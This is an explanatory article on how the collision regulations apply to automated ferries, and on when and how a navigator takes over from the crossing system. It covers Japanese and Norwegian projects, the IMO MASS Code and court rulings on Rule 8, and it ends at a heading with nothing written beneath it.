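# Collision avoidance at sea and the handover of control on automated ferries

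## The collision rules and the automated ferry

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs) determine which of two approaching vessels must keep clear and which must hold its course. They also set requirements for keeping watch, for speed, and for the lights and sound signals by which other vessels recognise a ship. The drafters wrote the rules for people on a bridge who look out of the window, judge another ship's heading from its lights, and turn their own ship.

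On a few ferries a computer now does much of that work. An automated crossing system, the software and sensors that steer a ferry from berth to berth, can hold the route and bring the ferry alongside the quay. On the most advanced ferries it can also steer around other vessels. A qualified navigator watches the system from the bridge or a control room ashore and must be able to take over. The COLREGs apply whether a person or the system is steering, so any takeover must happen while the ferry can still comply with them. How early that is depends on the rules and on how much the system does by itself.

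### Which waters and which vessels

Governments adopted the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1972) in London on 20 October 1972, and it came into force on 15 July 1977, replacing regulations of 1960. Under Article I, the states that join undertake to give effect to the rules, so a ship's officer usually meets them as national law. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, administers the convention. *COLREG*, IMO's outline of the treaty, groups the 41 rules into six parts: general provisions, steering and sailing, lights and shapes, sound and light signals, exemptions, and the auditing of member states. Four annexes hold technical detail. IMO lists seven sets of amendments, adopted between 1981 and 2013, which cover subjects such as traffic lanes, the placing of lights, distress signals and craft that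 fly just above the water, but not automatic steering.

Rule 1 applies the rules to all vessels on the high seas and in all connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. (The wording here follows *Navigation Rules* (2026) from NOAA, the United States' ocean agency, which prints the international text beside the American inland rules.) A Norwegian fjord and Japan's Seto Inland Sea both open onto the ocean, so the rules apply there. Local authorities may, however, make special rules for harbours, rivers, lakes and inland waterways, as long as these conform as closely as possible to the international ones.

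Local rules can change which vessel gives way. Under the international rule for crossing vessels, a ferry keeps clear of a motor vessel that approaches from its starboard (right-hand) side. Under the American Inland Rule 15(b), a power-driven vessel crossing a river instead keeps clear of one going up or down it, whichever side that vessel comes from. This rule applies on the Great Lakes, on the Mississippi and neighbouring rivers, and on other waters that the government specifies. An avoidance system that behaves correctly on a Norwegian fjord could therefore break the law on the Mississippi, so its designer has to find out which local rules apply on each route.

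The collision rules apply to a ferry even if it has no crew. Rule 3 defines a vessel as any watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water", with no mention of people aboard. Rule 1(e) lets a government accept less than full compliance from a vessel of special construction or purpose, but only for lights, shapes and sound signals. A government could not use it to excuse an automated ferry from the steering rules.

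### The steering rules

An avoidance system mostly has to follow Part B, the sixteen rules on steering and sailing (Rules 4 to 19), which has three sections. Rules 4 to 10 apply in any visibility, Rules 11 to 18 apply only between vessels in sight of one another, and Rule 19 applies to vessels that are not in sight of one another in or near fog, falling snow, heavy rain or similar conditions.

Under Rule 3(k), two vessels are in sight of one another only when one can be observed visually from the other, so a radar echo is not enough. The second section, which applies only to vessels in sight of one another, distinguishes a give-way vessel, which must keep clear, from a stand-on vessel, which must at first hold her course and speed. Two ships that have detected each other only by radar in fog do not have these roles. Rule 19 requires each of them to determine whether a risk of collision exists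 and, if it does, to take avoiding action in ample time. A ferry's software must therefore establish whether the other vessel is in sight before it can apply the right rules, and Rule 3 does not settle whether a camera image counts as visual observation.

Three rules from the first section govern everything that happens before a manoeuvre:

- Rule 5 requires a proper look-out at all times, by sight and hearing and by every other available means that suits the conditions, so as to make a full appraisal of the situation. (Who answers for the look-out while software steers is a question for the next section.)
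- Rule 6 requires a safe speed, one at which the vessel can take effective action and stop within a suitable distance. Visibility, traffic density and her own stopping distance all count, and a vessel with radar must also allow for small craft that the radar may miss.
- Rule 7 requires a vessel to use all available means to find out whether a risk of collision exists, and to assume that it does if there is any doubt. The risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. It may exist even when the bearing does change, especially at close range or near a tow or a very large ship.

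Rule 7 also forbids assumptions based on "scanty information, especially scanty radar information". This is probably the most demanding requirement in Part B for a system that relies largely on radar and radio signals to perceive its surroundings.

Once there is a risk of collision and the vessels are in sight of one another, the second section classifies the encounter by geometry. Under Rule 13, an overtaking vessel must keep clear of the other vessel until past her. A vessel is overtaking if she approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from that vessel's side). This covers a sector of 135 degrees around the other vessel's stern, where an observer at night sees only her sternlight. A later change of bearing does not turn the overtaking vessel into a crossing one.

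Under Rule 14, two power-driven vessels that meet head-on or nearly so must each turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. When two power-driven vessels are crossing, Rule 15 requires the one that has the other on her starboard side to give way and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing ahead of the other.

Under Rule 13, a vessel unsure whether she is overtaking must assume that she is, and under Rule 14, a vessel unsure whether a meeting is head-on must assume that it is. Only Rule 13 gives an angle, so an officer must judge, or a programmer must fix in advance, how far from straight ahead another vessel may lie before "nearly ahead" becomes a crossing. Under Rule 18, a motor vessel, including a ferry, must keep out of the way of sailing vessels, vessels fishing with gear that hampers them, and vessels that cannot manoeuvre normally, unless the rules on narrow channels,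 traffic lanes or overtaking require otherwise.

### Closest point of approach

People can check for a steady bearing by eye. Radar and tracking software express the same thing in two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the distance at which two vessels will pass if neither changes course or speed, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long that will take. The steering rules mention neither number, but a navigator who calculates them meets Rule 7's requirement for radar plotting or an equivalent systematic observation.

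In a simple example, a ferry heads due north at 10 knots. A cargo ship two nautical miles east and two nautical miles north of the ferry heads due west at the same speed. Their tracks cross two miles ahead of the ferry, and both vessels will reach that point in 12 minutes. On a radar screen with north at the top and the ferry fixed at the centre, the ship starts at the upper right and moves in a straight diagonal line to the centre. The CPA is zero and the TCPA is 12 minutes.

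Start the ship half a mile farther north and the diagonal shifts with her. It now misses the centre, and the ship passes ahead of the ferry. The shortest distance from the centre to the line is the CPA, about 0.35 miles or 650 metres, and she reaches that point after 13.5 minutes. For the two ships the ferry's navigator would observe this:

| Minutes from start | Ship on a collision course | Ship that passes ahead |
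|---|---|---|
| 0 | bearing 45°, 2.8 miles off | bearing 39°, 3.2 miles off |
| 6 | bearing 45°, 1.4 miles off | bearing 34°, 1.8 miles off |
| 12 | collision | bearing 0°, 0.5 miles off |

In general, if $r$ is the other vessel's position relative to the ferry and $v$ her velocity relative to the ferry, then

$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{r \cdot v}{|v|^2}, \qquad \text{CPA} = |r + v \cdot \text{TCPA}|.$$

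The second ship's bearing changes by only five degrees in the first six minutes, then by 34 in the next six. From far off, a fairly safe pass and a collision look much alike, and Rule 7 does not specify how many degrees count as an "appreciable" change. Small errors in the estimated course also affect the CPA, which falls from 650 metres to about 500 if the ship that passes ahead is really steering three degrees south of west.

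The calculation of both numbers assumes that neither vessel changes course or speed. This is false on every ferry crossing, since the ferry speeds up after leaving one berth and slows down before the next. A system can allow for this if it has the ferry's speed plan, but it will not have the other ship's plan. The calculation also treats both vessels as points, though a large ferry may be 120 metres long.

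### What the system does and what it leaves to the navigator

Shipping companies and journalists use the word "autonomous" for several different abilities, each of which leaves the navigator with different work.

A track-keeping autopilot holds the vessel on a line drawn on the electronic chart and corrects for wind and current. It does not adjust for other vessels. The navigator sets the speed, keeps the look-out and takes any action needed to avoid a collision.

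Automatic crossing also controls speed. The ferry accelerates away from the quay, follows the line across and slows down near the far side. Norwegian ferries have had this function for some time. VesselFinder's *Havyard delivers its first battery powered ferry with automatic fjord crossing* reported it on an earlier battery ferry run by Fjord1, the operator of the Norwegian service discussed below. Here too, the ferry may follow its plan exactly and still head straight for a yacht, because the function does not include avoiding traffic.

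Automatic docking takes over the last stretch, where the ferry has to stop in the right place beside a fixed structure, whatever the wind. This requires precise measurement of position and fine control of thrust. The COLREGs matter little here unless another vessel is leaving the berth or lying near it.

Automatic avoidance requires the software to apply the collision rules. The system has to detect another vessel, estimate its course and speed, work out the closest point of approach and the time to it, establish which rule applies and who gives way, and then choose a manoeuvre that satisfies that rule. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. For example, a system may track a fishing boat accurately but treat it as an ordinary motor vessel, and so hold course when Rule 18 requires the ferry to keep clear.

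Supervision from ashore is separate from the four steering functions, because it concerns where the people are and not what the machine does. A remote operation centre, a control room on land that watches one or more vessels, could serve a ferry with a plain autopilot or one with full collision avoidance. Some centres only monitor, while others may also steer and so take part in handovers of control. The navigator's duties on an "autonomous ferry" depend on which of the four steering functions is working on that day's crossing and whether anyone ashore can steer.

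### Ferries in service and under construction

In a December 2018 demonstration by Rolls-Royce and the Finnish state operator Finferries, the car ferry *Falco* crossed between Parainen and Nauvo under automatic control and returned under remote control from Turku.

The Japanese *Olympia Dream Seto* is the ferry that has since gone furthest in service. The 65.56-metre ferry has room for 500 people and makes four round trips a day between Shin-Okayama Port and Tonosho Port on the island of Shodoshima, according to The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026). Its system passed the transport ministry's screening on 5 December 2025. At a demonstration five days later, the captain watched the route and the surrounding ships on a monitor and touched no controls. The system detected ships that the organisers had put in the ferry's way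 and worked out a route around them. It also docked and undocked the ferry.

Shipyards fitted all this to an existing vessel in three stages between November 2023 and June 2025. Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry* reports that Mitsubishi Shipbuilding, Mitsui E&S Shipbuilding and Japan Marine Science each developed an avoidance function, then compared the results and refined them together. They aimed for a quality "close to that of collision avoidance piloting carried out by a human crew". That is a sensible standard for crowded waters, but neither account of the project gives passing distances, the number of encounters, or how the companies scored a manoeuvre. Ships that an organiser has placed in the way are also easier to avoid than a skipper who does something unexpected.

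Baird Maritime describes the ferry that made the sailings beginning on 11 December 2025 as an "unmanned vessel", but The Japan News reports that a crew was on board to monitor the trips and respond in emergencies. There must have been a crew, since Baird Maritime itself mentions a link between the system, the crew and operators on land. The ferry can sail in designated waters without anyone intervening. Baird Maritime gave the end of March 2026 as the planned start of commercial operation as an autonomous vessel, with familiarisation voyages carrying passengers until then.

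Staff on land support the ship from a van full of screens, which stood at Shin-Okayama Port on the day of the demonstration. They analyse the weather and watch the ship's equipment for faults. Neither account suggests that they can steer. The project's backers hope that such ships will ease crew shortages and prevent accidents, and an official of the Nippon Foundation, which leads the project, told The Japan News that human error was responsible for 80% of maritime accidents. Nobody has a matching count of the accidents people prevented, so the figure is little help in estimating how many would remain if software took the helm.

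Norway's project is larger and will start on the crossing between Lavik and Oppedal, which carries the E39 trunk road over the Sognefjord about 100 kilometres north of Bergen. Fjord1 (2024) ranked it the ninth busiest ferry route in Norway, with traffic equivalent to 1.2 million cars in 2022. In January 2024 the company announced a contract with the Norwegian Public Roads Administration to run the route with four new ferries from 2026 to 2034, with a possible extension of up to three years. The contract lists 23 functions to automate, which together should let the ferries run the route by themselves. It also requires a control centre ashore to monitor the ferries and possibly control them remotely, which would give people on land a more active role than their Japanese counterparts appear to have.

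HAV Group (2024), a shipbuilding technology company, announced in May 2024 that the system comes from its subsidiary Norwegian Electric Systems. According to Ferry Shipping News' *Fjord1 awards Norwegian Electric Systems autonomous navigation scope* (2024), the route is 5.6 kilometres long and takes 20 minutes, an average of about 9 knots. Ships going up and down the fjord cross the ferry's path, and she must give way to those on her starboard side. These are outbound ships when she is heading north to Lavik and inbound ships when she is heading south. Four ferries work the route, so they will also routinely meet head-on.

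The navigator has little time for any of this. If the ferry reaches mid-fjord ten minutes after leaving the quay, a ship making 12 knots that will be there at the same moment is only two nautical miles from that spot at departure. Much of the traffic that will matter during a crossing is therefore already within radar range when the ferry leaves, unless a headland hides it, and the navigator may need to think about it before the system starts the run.

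The new ferries are late. *Markedsoversikt for ferje per 1. januar 2025* (2025), from the roads administration, Statens vegvesen, listed 1 September 2026 as Fjord1's start date. Four days before then, Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026) reported that Fjord1 would begin without them. Two of the previous operator's ferries and two older ones from Fjord1's fleet are standing in. The four new ferries, *Skagastøl*, *Fanaraaken*, *Ringstind* and *Storebjørn*, are fully electric and 120 metres long, with room for 120 cars and 399 passengers each. Fjord1 expected the Tersan yard in Türkiye to deliver them during the autumn, and planned to test them before bringing them into service one at a time. The undated trade article *New milestone for autonomous ferries in full-scale operation* describes all four as delivered, but it was based on the launch of the third and fourth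 hulls. No report of any of them reaching Norway had appeared by early October 2026.

If the rest of the timetable holds, automatic crossing and docking will begin in January 2027, and what Ferry Shipping News calls autonomous navigation will follow in 2028. The first date is doubtful because the ferries are late. The order of the steps matters more to the navigator than the dates. If automatic collision avoidance arrives only with the last step, as the separate dates suggest, the ferries will steer themselves across the fjord and into the berth for about a year while people handle all collision avoidance. The navigator would have to take over whenever the ferry needed to move out of the way, and would otherwise have very little to do.

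## Who is responsible while the system steers

During that year on the Sognefjord, the owner, the master and the crew will be responsible for every crossing, including those on which nobody touches the controls. Rule 2 of the COLREGs lists them, but not the software or the company that wrote it. Before the ferry leaves the berth, the people on board need to know which of them is in command, who is keeping the look-out, and in what conditions the authorities allow the system to steer.

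### Neglect and departure from the rules

Under Rule 2(a), nothing in the COLREGs exonerates a vessel, or her owner, master or crew, from the consequences of neglecting the rules or any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the special circumstances may require. A master can therefore be at fault even if the ferry kept to every steering rule, for example if he let the system go on steering after its radar had begun to lose small boats in heavy rain.

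Rule 2(a) only takes away excuses, including the excuse that the system was steering. Penalties and damages come from national law, through fines, the loss of an officer's certificate or a claim by the other ship's owner. A government's approval of a crossing system is some evidence that the owner bought a suitable one, but poor evidence that using it in a particular night's traffic was careful.

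Suppose a system fails to recognise a fishing boat with her nets out, as in the earlier example, and the ferry hits her in breach of Rule 18. If the owner knew that the system misidentified such boats and sent the ferry out anyway, the owner neglected a precaution. A master who let the system steer across a busy fishing ground also neglected a precaution, as did a navigator who saw the nets and left the system engaged. If none of them could have known, the fault may lie with the software company. The owner might then recover money from it under the purchase contract, but the fisherman will probably claim against the ferry first.

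People ashore fit the list less clearly. An operator in a remote operation centre may do exactly what an officer on the bridge does, but the COLREGs do not define "crew", and it is unclear whether the word covers someone who never boards the ship. It is even less clear if a separate company owns the centre. The owner remains on the list either way, so the fisherman can still claim against the owner. The operator's own liability depends on national law.

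Rule 2(b) allows a vessel to depart from the rules when special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels involved, make that necessary to avoid immediate danger. Saving time or believing that another manoeuvre would be neater does not justify a departure. If two of the four Lavik–Oppedal ferries meet head-on, Rule 14 requires both to turn to starboard. If a kayak lies close on one ferry's starboard bow, its navigator may turn to port instead, but only if no other action would avoid hitting the kayak.

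An officer can recognise such a case on sight, but a designer has to describe it in advance, specifying how close the kayak must be, how many seconds must remain, and which forbidden manoeuvre then becomes acceptable. Rule 2(b) gives no numbers. If the designer sets the threshold too low, the ferry will break rules that other skippers expect her to follow, and if it is too high, she will obey Rule 14 and hit the kayak. Leaving these cases to the navigator is risky because they are the ones in which the navigator has the least time.

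An owner who pleaded the system's weaknesses as one of the "limitations of the vessels involved" would probably have little success, since the owner chose the system and could have left it switched off. Other skippers could make allowances for the ferry only if they knew it was steering itself, but it looks like any other ferry because the COLREGs provide no light, shape or sound signal for a vessel under automatic steering.

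### Can sensors keep a look-out?

Rule 5 requires a look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions. A navigator who stands on the bridge and looks out of the window meets this requirement whether or not software is steering. Compliance is less clear when cameras and microphones replace the navigator's eyes and ears, or when the navigator sits ashore and sees the fjord only on a screen.

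The wording of Rule 5 gives some support to keeping a look-out with sensors. The rule applies to "every vessel" and doesn't mention officers or seamen. Its stated purpose is a full appraisal, and on a dark night a thermal camera may contribute more to that than a tired officer's eyes. There is also a precedent in SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which normally requires a ship with a totally enclosed bridge to have a sound reception system or some other means for the officer to hear outside signals and tell their direction. An officer who listens through a loudspeaker is still keeping a look-out by hearing, so watching a camera image might count as keeping one by sight.

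The words "as well as" count against this. They make sight and hearing the minimum and add every other means to them. Radar is plainly one of the other means. If a camera feeding a computer is another, it can supplement sight but never replace it. SOLAS also sets out how much of the sea an officer must be able to see from the bridge, and it has no general rule that lets a camera replace that view. An appraisal also requires more than a list of detected objects. An officer who sees a child standing up in a rowing boat draws a conclusion from it, and software that only reports "small craft, 300 metres" does not do that part of the look-out.

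The strength of these arguments depends on who, if anyone, is watching. A person ashore who follows live pictures and sound is still using sight and hearing and can still make the appraisal. The practical weaknesses are that a camera has a limited field of view and may flatten distances, and that the look-out stops whenever the radio link fails, although Rule 5 requires it "at all times". The case for software with nobody watching is much weaker, because it depends on a reading of "sight" that the drafters of 1972 are very unlikely to have had in mind. A captain on board who relied on a monitor alone would be in much the same position as an operator ashore, though the captain who watched a monitor at the *Olympia Dream Seto* demonstration could also look out of the windows.

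IMO has addressed watchkeeping on autonomous ships but has not changed the look-out requirement. Its earlier review of the safety treaties, outlined on IMO's *Autonomous shipping* page, listed watchkeeping among the potential gaps for these ships. The training and watchkeeping convention, known as STCW, requires the officer of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location such as the chartroom. Paragraph 14.1.3 of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) uses that phrase to let a government treat a remote operation centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, so that the watchkeeping provisions can apply to people who work there. Under paragraph 14.3, remote operators may keep a safe watch without being on board.

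A watch and a look-out are different duties, however, and the word "look-out" does not appear in the code's chapters on watchkeeping and navigation. The navigation chapter calls for compliance with the COLREGs and for the system to have "adequate situational awareness". A government that approves a shore-based watch therefore has to decide for itself whether Rule 5 permits it, and a court in another country may later disagree.

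### The MASS Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ship, which the code defines as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The code has applied voluntarily since 1 July 2026, and nearly all its provisions use "should". It applies to a ship only if automation augments or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do in running the ship. It then covers each such function, even if people on board handle all the rest.

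The code does not cover ferries. It applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, which deals with international voyages. A ferry on the Sognefjord or the Seto Inland Sea is excluded both because it carries passengers and because it never leaves the country. The committee invited governments to apply the code to cargo ships of less than 500 gross tonnage as well, but did not invite them to apply it to passenger ships.

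IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), several delegations called the dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious. It kept 2030 as its target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit that date.

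In the meantime, governments are to collect evidence in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. The working group ran out of time to discuss how this phase should work and passed the task to the committee's next session. That session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so it has decided nothing yet and the May text still stands. A mandatory code would be a new part of SOLAS. Unless governments widened its scope, it too would not apply to domestic ferries.

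The code is still worth a ferry navigator's attention because it is the only international text that describes in any detail how people and an automatic navigation system should share control of a ship. After a ferry accident, a lawyer could also cite it to show what a careful owner would have done.

Every MASS should have a human master who is responsible for her at all times, whatever the mode of operation. The master may be on board or in a remote operation centre. The master may change during a voyage, but only one person may be responsible at any moment. That passage of the code does not limit a master to one ship. Anyone who takes over command in a centre should first have enough time to become familiar with the ship and her situation.

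Another provision, which matters more for ferries, is that the master should be on board if crew or other people are. A government that applied this to passenger ships would rule out a shore-based master on every crossing with passengers. A remote operation centre could still monitor the ferry, and perhaps steer it, but the master would be aboard.

The limits on what the master may delegate are less clear. The committee agreed that the code needed no separate provisions "at this stage" on delegating the master's tasks and duties. During the debate on the trial phase, some delegations wanted a careful assessment of the roles of the master and the remote operation centre. For now, a master can be responsible for a ship that an operator 50 kilometres away is steering, and the two must rely on the company's own procedures to see how their duties are divided.

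Under paragraph 8.7 of the code, crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's output, supervise the system and override it. The override should be simple to use, work independently of the system and give control immediately. Crew and operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over without putting the task at risk, and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to grasp the situation before they assume responsibility. The code doesn't specify a number of seconds or minutes, so the alarm's designer has to determine one.

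Shani Friedman, a specialist in the law of the sea, doubts that any function can be completely autonomous if a person must always stand ready to take it over (*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, 2026). She worked from the code's last draft because the final text was not yet public. The adopted definition counts a system as autonomous if it determines its actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". This reduces the problem a little, because a person can be on call for when those conditions end, but her objection does hold for a ship with nobody on call.

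Friedman also finds it unclear whether software could run a remote operation centre. The adopted text describes a remote operator as a qualified person, but its definition of an "agent" that performs or supervises control actions includes both humans and software. Crew and remote operators must be able and prepared to take over, which suggests the role is meant for people. A ferry company would find it hard to reconcile an unstaffed centre at night with paragraph 8.7.

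The code describes operating limits at two levels. Each automatic function has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it works as intended. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which covers the limits of all its functions along with its working area, the weather, the traffic and the division of tasks between people and machines.

If a ferry's cameras fail in daylight, the avoidance function may be outside its limits. The ferry as a whole can stay within its own limits if the navigator takes over the look-out and the concept of operations, the document that describes how the ferry is to work, provides for this. The code calls this condition a degraded state. The crossing can continue, but the people on the bridge have more work. The system should be able to detect when it is outside its own limits, but it may not detect every breach.

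An annex suggests what to write down: wind, sea state, visibility, depth, current, day or night, radio coverage, speed and traffic density. Its example for traffic is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, with the value of X left to the applicant. This measure suits a cargo ship at sea, but the route from Lavik to Oppedal is only three nautical miles long. When all four ferries are running, each has the other three within six nautical miles, even without other traffic. A more useful limit for such a ferry would count vessels crossing in the next few minutes, or small craft near the track.

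A ship that leaves her envelope should enter a fallback state that the owner has defined and tested beforehand. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the environment until the ship is back within her envelope. A ship may have several fallback states, for different failures or stretches of the route, and should notify the crew and remote operators when she enters one. The code does not prescribe stopping, slowing or any other manoeuvre, and whether a ferry that stops in front of a crossing ship still complies with the COLREGs is a separate, difficult question. If the fallback fails, contingency plans take over.

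### How a ferry gets her approval

For a domestic ferry, the national authority decides. In Norway this is the Norwegian Maritime Authority. Its circular RSV 12-2020 covers building or installing automated functions meant to let a ship run wholly or partly without crew. The circular relies on MSC.1/Circ.1455, an older IMO procedure for approving alternative designs. Under that procedure, an owner may depart from a prescribed arrangement after demonstrating that the alternative is at least as safe.

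The MASS Code builds on the same guidelines, and its approval chapter describes such a procedure. The applicant, usually the owner or the shipyard, first submits a concept of operations and a broad risk assessment. It then provides more detail in a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines, an analysis of every rule from which the design deviates, and a test plan. Testing follows, in which simulation may support trials on the full-size ship but not replace them. The authority then gives its final approval and may attach conditions. The steps can overlap, and the standard throughout is the safety expected of a conventional ship.

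Approval covers a particular arrangement, so if the owner changes the equipment or the way the ship operates, the affected part of the risk assessment has to be redone. IMO gives the example of a remote operation centre whose staff are approved to control one ship. Adding a second ship may mean that the assumptions behind that approval need to be reassessed. The same would apply to a centre that starts with the first Lavik–Oppedal ferry and takes on the other three as they enter service.

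An alternative-design approval can replace prescribed equipment or an arrangement on the bridge, but not a steering or look-out rule, because the dispensation in Rule 1(e) does not cover those rules. Even if an authority is satisfied that a set of cameras is as safe as a person at the window, the owner must still show that the ferry complies with Rule 5.

Japan approved the ships through its ship inspection and restricted the *Olympia Dream Seto* to designated waters. It also reported to IMO that this stage of its autonomous ship project uses four vessels and two remote operation centres, and aims to establish both the regulatory and the technical foundations for commercial service. Other governments may therefore learn more from the conditions Japan attaches to its approvals than from the fact that the ships passed inspection.

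### What the navigator needs to know before departure

The owner or builder proposes the operating limits, and the authority approves them and may add conditions. The master then decides whether each crossing falls within those limits. He can apply stricter limits but not looser ones, and Rule 2(a) may oblige him to be stricter, for example when a regatta that the designers did not foresee fills the fjord.

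A cargo ship under the MASS Code should carry a record that sets out her modes of operation, limits, fallback states and contingency plans. The code also calls for clear communication of any operating conditions to the people concerned. A ferry's paperwork may look different, but her navigator needs the same facts in a form that can be checked at the quay:

- Which functions are on for this crossing, and which vessels or situations remain the navigator's job. On the Norwegian ferries this may change from one software release to the next.
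- The actual figures for wind, visibility, current and traffic, and who checks each one. A wind gauge can raise an alarm by itself. A fishing fleet on the move may be known only to someone who listened to the radio that morning.
- Which failures end automatic steering at once and which merely add to the navigator's work, such as the loss of a camera.
- What the ferry does if she leaves her limits and nobody acts, and on which parts of the route that would be dangerous.
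- Who is master, who is keeping the look-out, and who has the controls now, on board or ashore.

Conditions also have to stay within the system's limits for the whole crossing. Suppose the system may steer only when visibility is at least one nautical mile, and it is clear at Lavik but a fog bank has cut visibility to half a mile off Oppedal. The ferry would be within her limits when she left the quay but outside them before she arrived. The system would then call the navigator to take over in the fog, possibly just as a ship he could see from Lavik disappears from view and Rule 19 replaces the rules on giving way. A navigator who knows the limit can foresee this at the berth and either steer the ferry himself from the start or wait for the fog to clear.

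## What Rule 8 requires: ample time, clear action and good seamanship

Rule 8 of the COLREGs governs how a ferry avoids another vessel, whether the automated system or the navigator is in control. It applies in any visibility and binds both give-way and stand-on vessels. A navigator can foresee fog at the berth, but a yacht that ignores the rules may force him to take over in mid-crossing without warning. A takeover here means any moment when the navigator assumes control, whether or not the system alerted him. None of the rule's six paragraphs mentions a change of control, but they limit how late a takeover can come and what the navigator may do afterwards.

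### How much time is ample

Rule 8(a) requires action to avoid collision to be "positive, made in ample time" and taken with due regard to good seamanship, if circumstances allow. It sets no figure in minutes or miles, because what counts as ample depends on the ships' speed and handling, the room to turn, the visibility and the other traffic. Ample time is more than the time a ferry needs to miss the other ship, so a navigator who takes over one minute before impact and swerves may prevent the collision and still have breached the rule.

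In *The Maloja II*, an English judgment of 1993, Mr Justice Sheen read the rules as a structure for keeping ships out of situations in which officers must take decisions "without time for proper thought". An officer should manoeuvre while he can still decide calmly and on adequate information. On an automated ferry, the navigator must therefore find the other vessel, work out who gives way and choose a manoeuvre between the time he is called and the last moment at which action still meets the rules. This time budget ends well before the predicted collision.

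*Report on the investigation of the collision between the bulk carrier Polesie* (2026), from the United Kingdom's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), concludes that a give-way vessel should in general act about 12 minutes before the expected collision. It takes this figure from two judgments of the Admiralty Court, which hears shipping cases in London: *Samco Europe v MSC Prestige* (2011) and *Sun Cross v Rickmers Genoa* (2010). It cites *FMG Sydney v MSC Apollo* (2023) for a passing distance of at least one nautical mile when crossing ahead of another vessel, with half a mile acceptable when passing astern or on opposite courses.

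Cockcroft and Lameijer's *A Guide to the Collision Avoidance Rules*, which MAIB also consulted, suggests that a close-quarters situation begins at two to three miles in restricted visibility, and at about one mile when ships are in sight of one another. Its timings are meant for the open sea. MAIB adds that traffic, weather, speed and handling make exact definitions difficult.

Twelve minutes is too long for the route from Lavik to Oppedal, where the whole crossing takes 20. A ferry that is going to meet a ship in mid-fjord, ten minutes out, would have to act two minutes before leaving the quay. The master can treat departure as the avoiding action and wait until the ship has passed, or accept less time and compensate with larger turns or a lower speed. A court would probably accept either in the right circumstances, but a system with its alarm set to 12 minutes would sound it at the berth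 on every busy day.

A vessel that takes the correct action late can still share the blame for a collision. In *Monford Management Ltd (Owners of the KIVELI) v Afina Navigation Ltd*, decided in May 2025, the Admiralty Court found that two ships had met head-on in a strait off southern Greece, where Rule 14 required both to turn to starboard. *Kiveli* turned to port. *Afina I* acted within the rules but not promptly enough, so the court found her at fault too, although it judged *Kiveli*'s faults substantially greater. If a ferry's automated system called the navigator late, the ferry's owner could likewise share the blame, even if the navigator then did everything right.

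Seafarers do not seem to want Rule 8 itself to specify a number. Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022), in *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, surveyed licensed deck officers and concluded that the COLREGs should not be quantified. They also list "early" and "substantial" among the terms the navigator has to interpret. The programmer of an avoidance system has to define these terms in advance.

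### One turn that others can see

Rule 8(b) requires any change of course or speed to avoid collision to be "large enough to be readily apparent" to another vessel by eye or radar, if circumstances admit. A vessel should also avoid "a succession of small alterations". The officer on the other ship does not know what is happening on the ferry's bridge and has to work out from her hull or lights whether she is giving way.

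A takeover can unintentionally produce a succession of small course alterations. Suppose the system turns the ferry 10 degrees to starboard for a crossing ship. The navigator thinks this is too little, takes over and adds 10 degrees, then another 10 when the ship's bearing still hardly changes. The ferry has now turned 30 degrees, which might have been enough in a single turn, but from the other ship it seems to be wandering. If the navigator instead turns to port, he cancels the system's turn, and the other ship's officer may see no action at all.

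A navigator who takes over mid-turn needs to know what the system is doing. If the turn is in the right direction, he should enlarge it in one movement. If it is in the wrong direction, he has to reverse it boldly while the other vessel still has time to notice.

The judge in *The Billings Victory* (1949) said the give-way vessel must act "handsomely", leaving the other vessel in no possible doubt about what she is doing. The container ship *MSC Apollo* did the opposite off Tianjin in 2020, making several turns to port and trying to cross the bow of the ore carrier *FMG Sydney*, according to the law firm Kennedys' note *Mariners urged to observe the ‘bright light’ of the crossing rule*. The court held *MSC Apollo* solely to blame. Mondaq's *FMG Hong Kong Shipping Ltd, the Demise Charterers of FMG SYDNEY* reports that the Court of Appeal allowed a further appeal only on whether the head-on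 rule applied, and left the findings of fault unchanged.

Rule 8(c) adds that a change of course alone "may be the most effective action" if there is enough sea room. The turn must be made in good time, be substantial and not lead to another close-quarters situation. The later a vessel turns, the further it has to turn.

Take a ferry heading north at 9 knots on a collision course with a ship heading west at 12 knots. The ferry must give way, and she turns to starboard so as to pass half a mile from the ship. The formula for the closest point of approach gives the latest moment for each size of turn, if one ignores the time the ferry takes to swing:

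| Turn to starboard | Latest moment before the expected collision | Distance between the vessels then |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 20 minutes | 5.1 miles |
| 30 degrees | 10 minutes | 2.5 miles |
| 60 degrees | 5 minutes | 1.2 miles |

A 15-degree turn would have to begin 20 minutes ahead, which is the length of the Lavik–Oppedal crossing. If the two tracks meet in mid-fjord, a 30-degree turn must begin as the ferry leaves the quay, and a 60-degree turn no more than five minutes later. If the system calls the navigator only at that point, he must make a very large turn immediately.

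He may not have room to turn 60 degrees either. The ferry may be too close to the shore, or a second ship may be following a mile behind the first, in which case the turn may put the ferry across the second ship's bow. In those cases he has to reduce speed as well.

### Until the other vessel is past and clear

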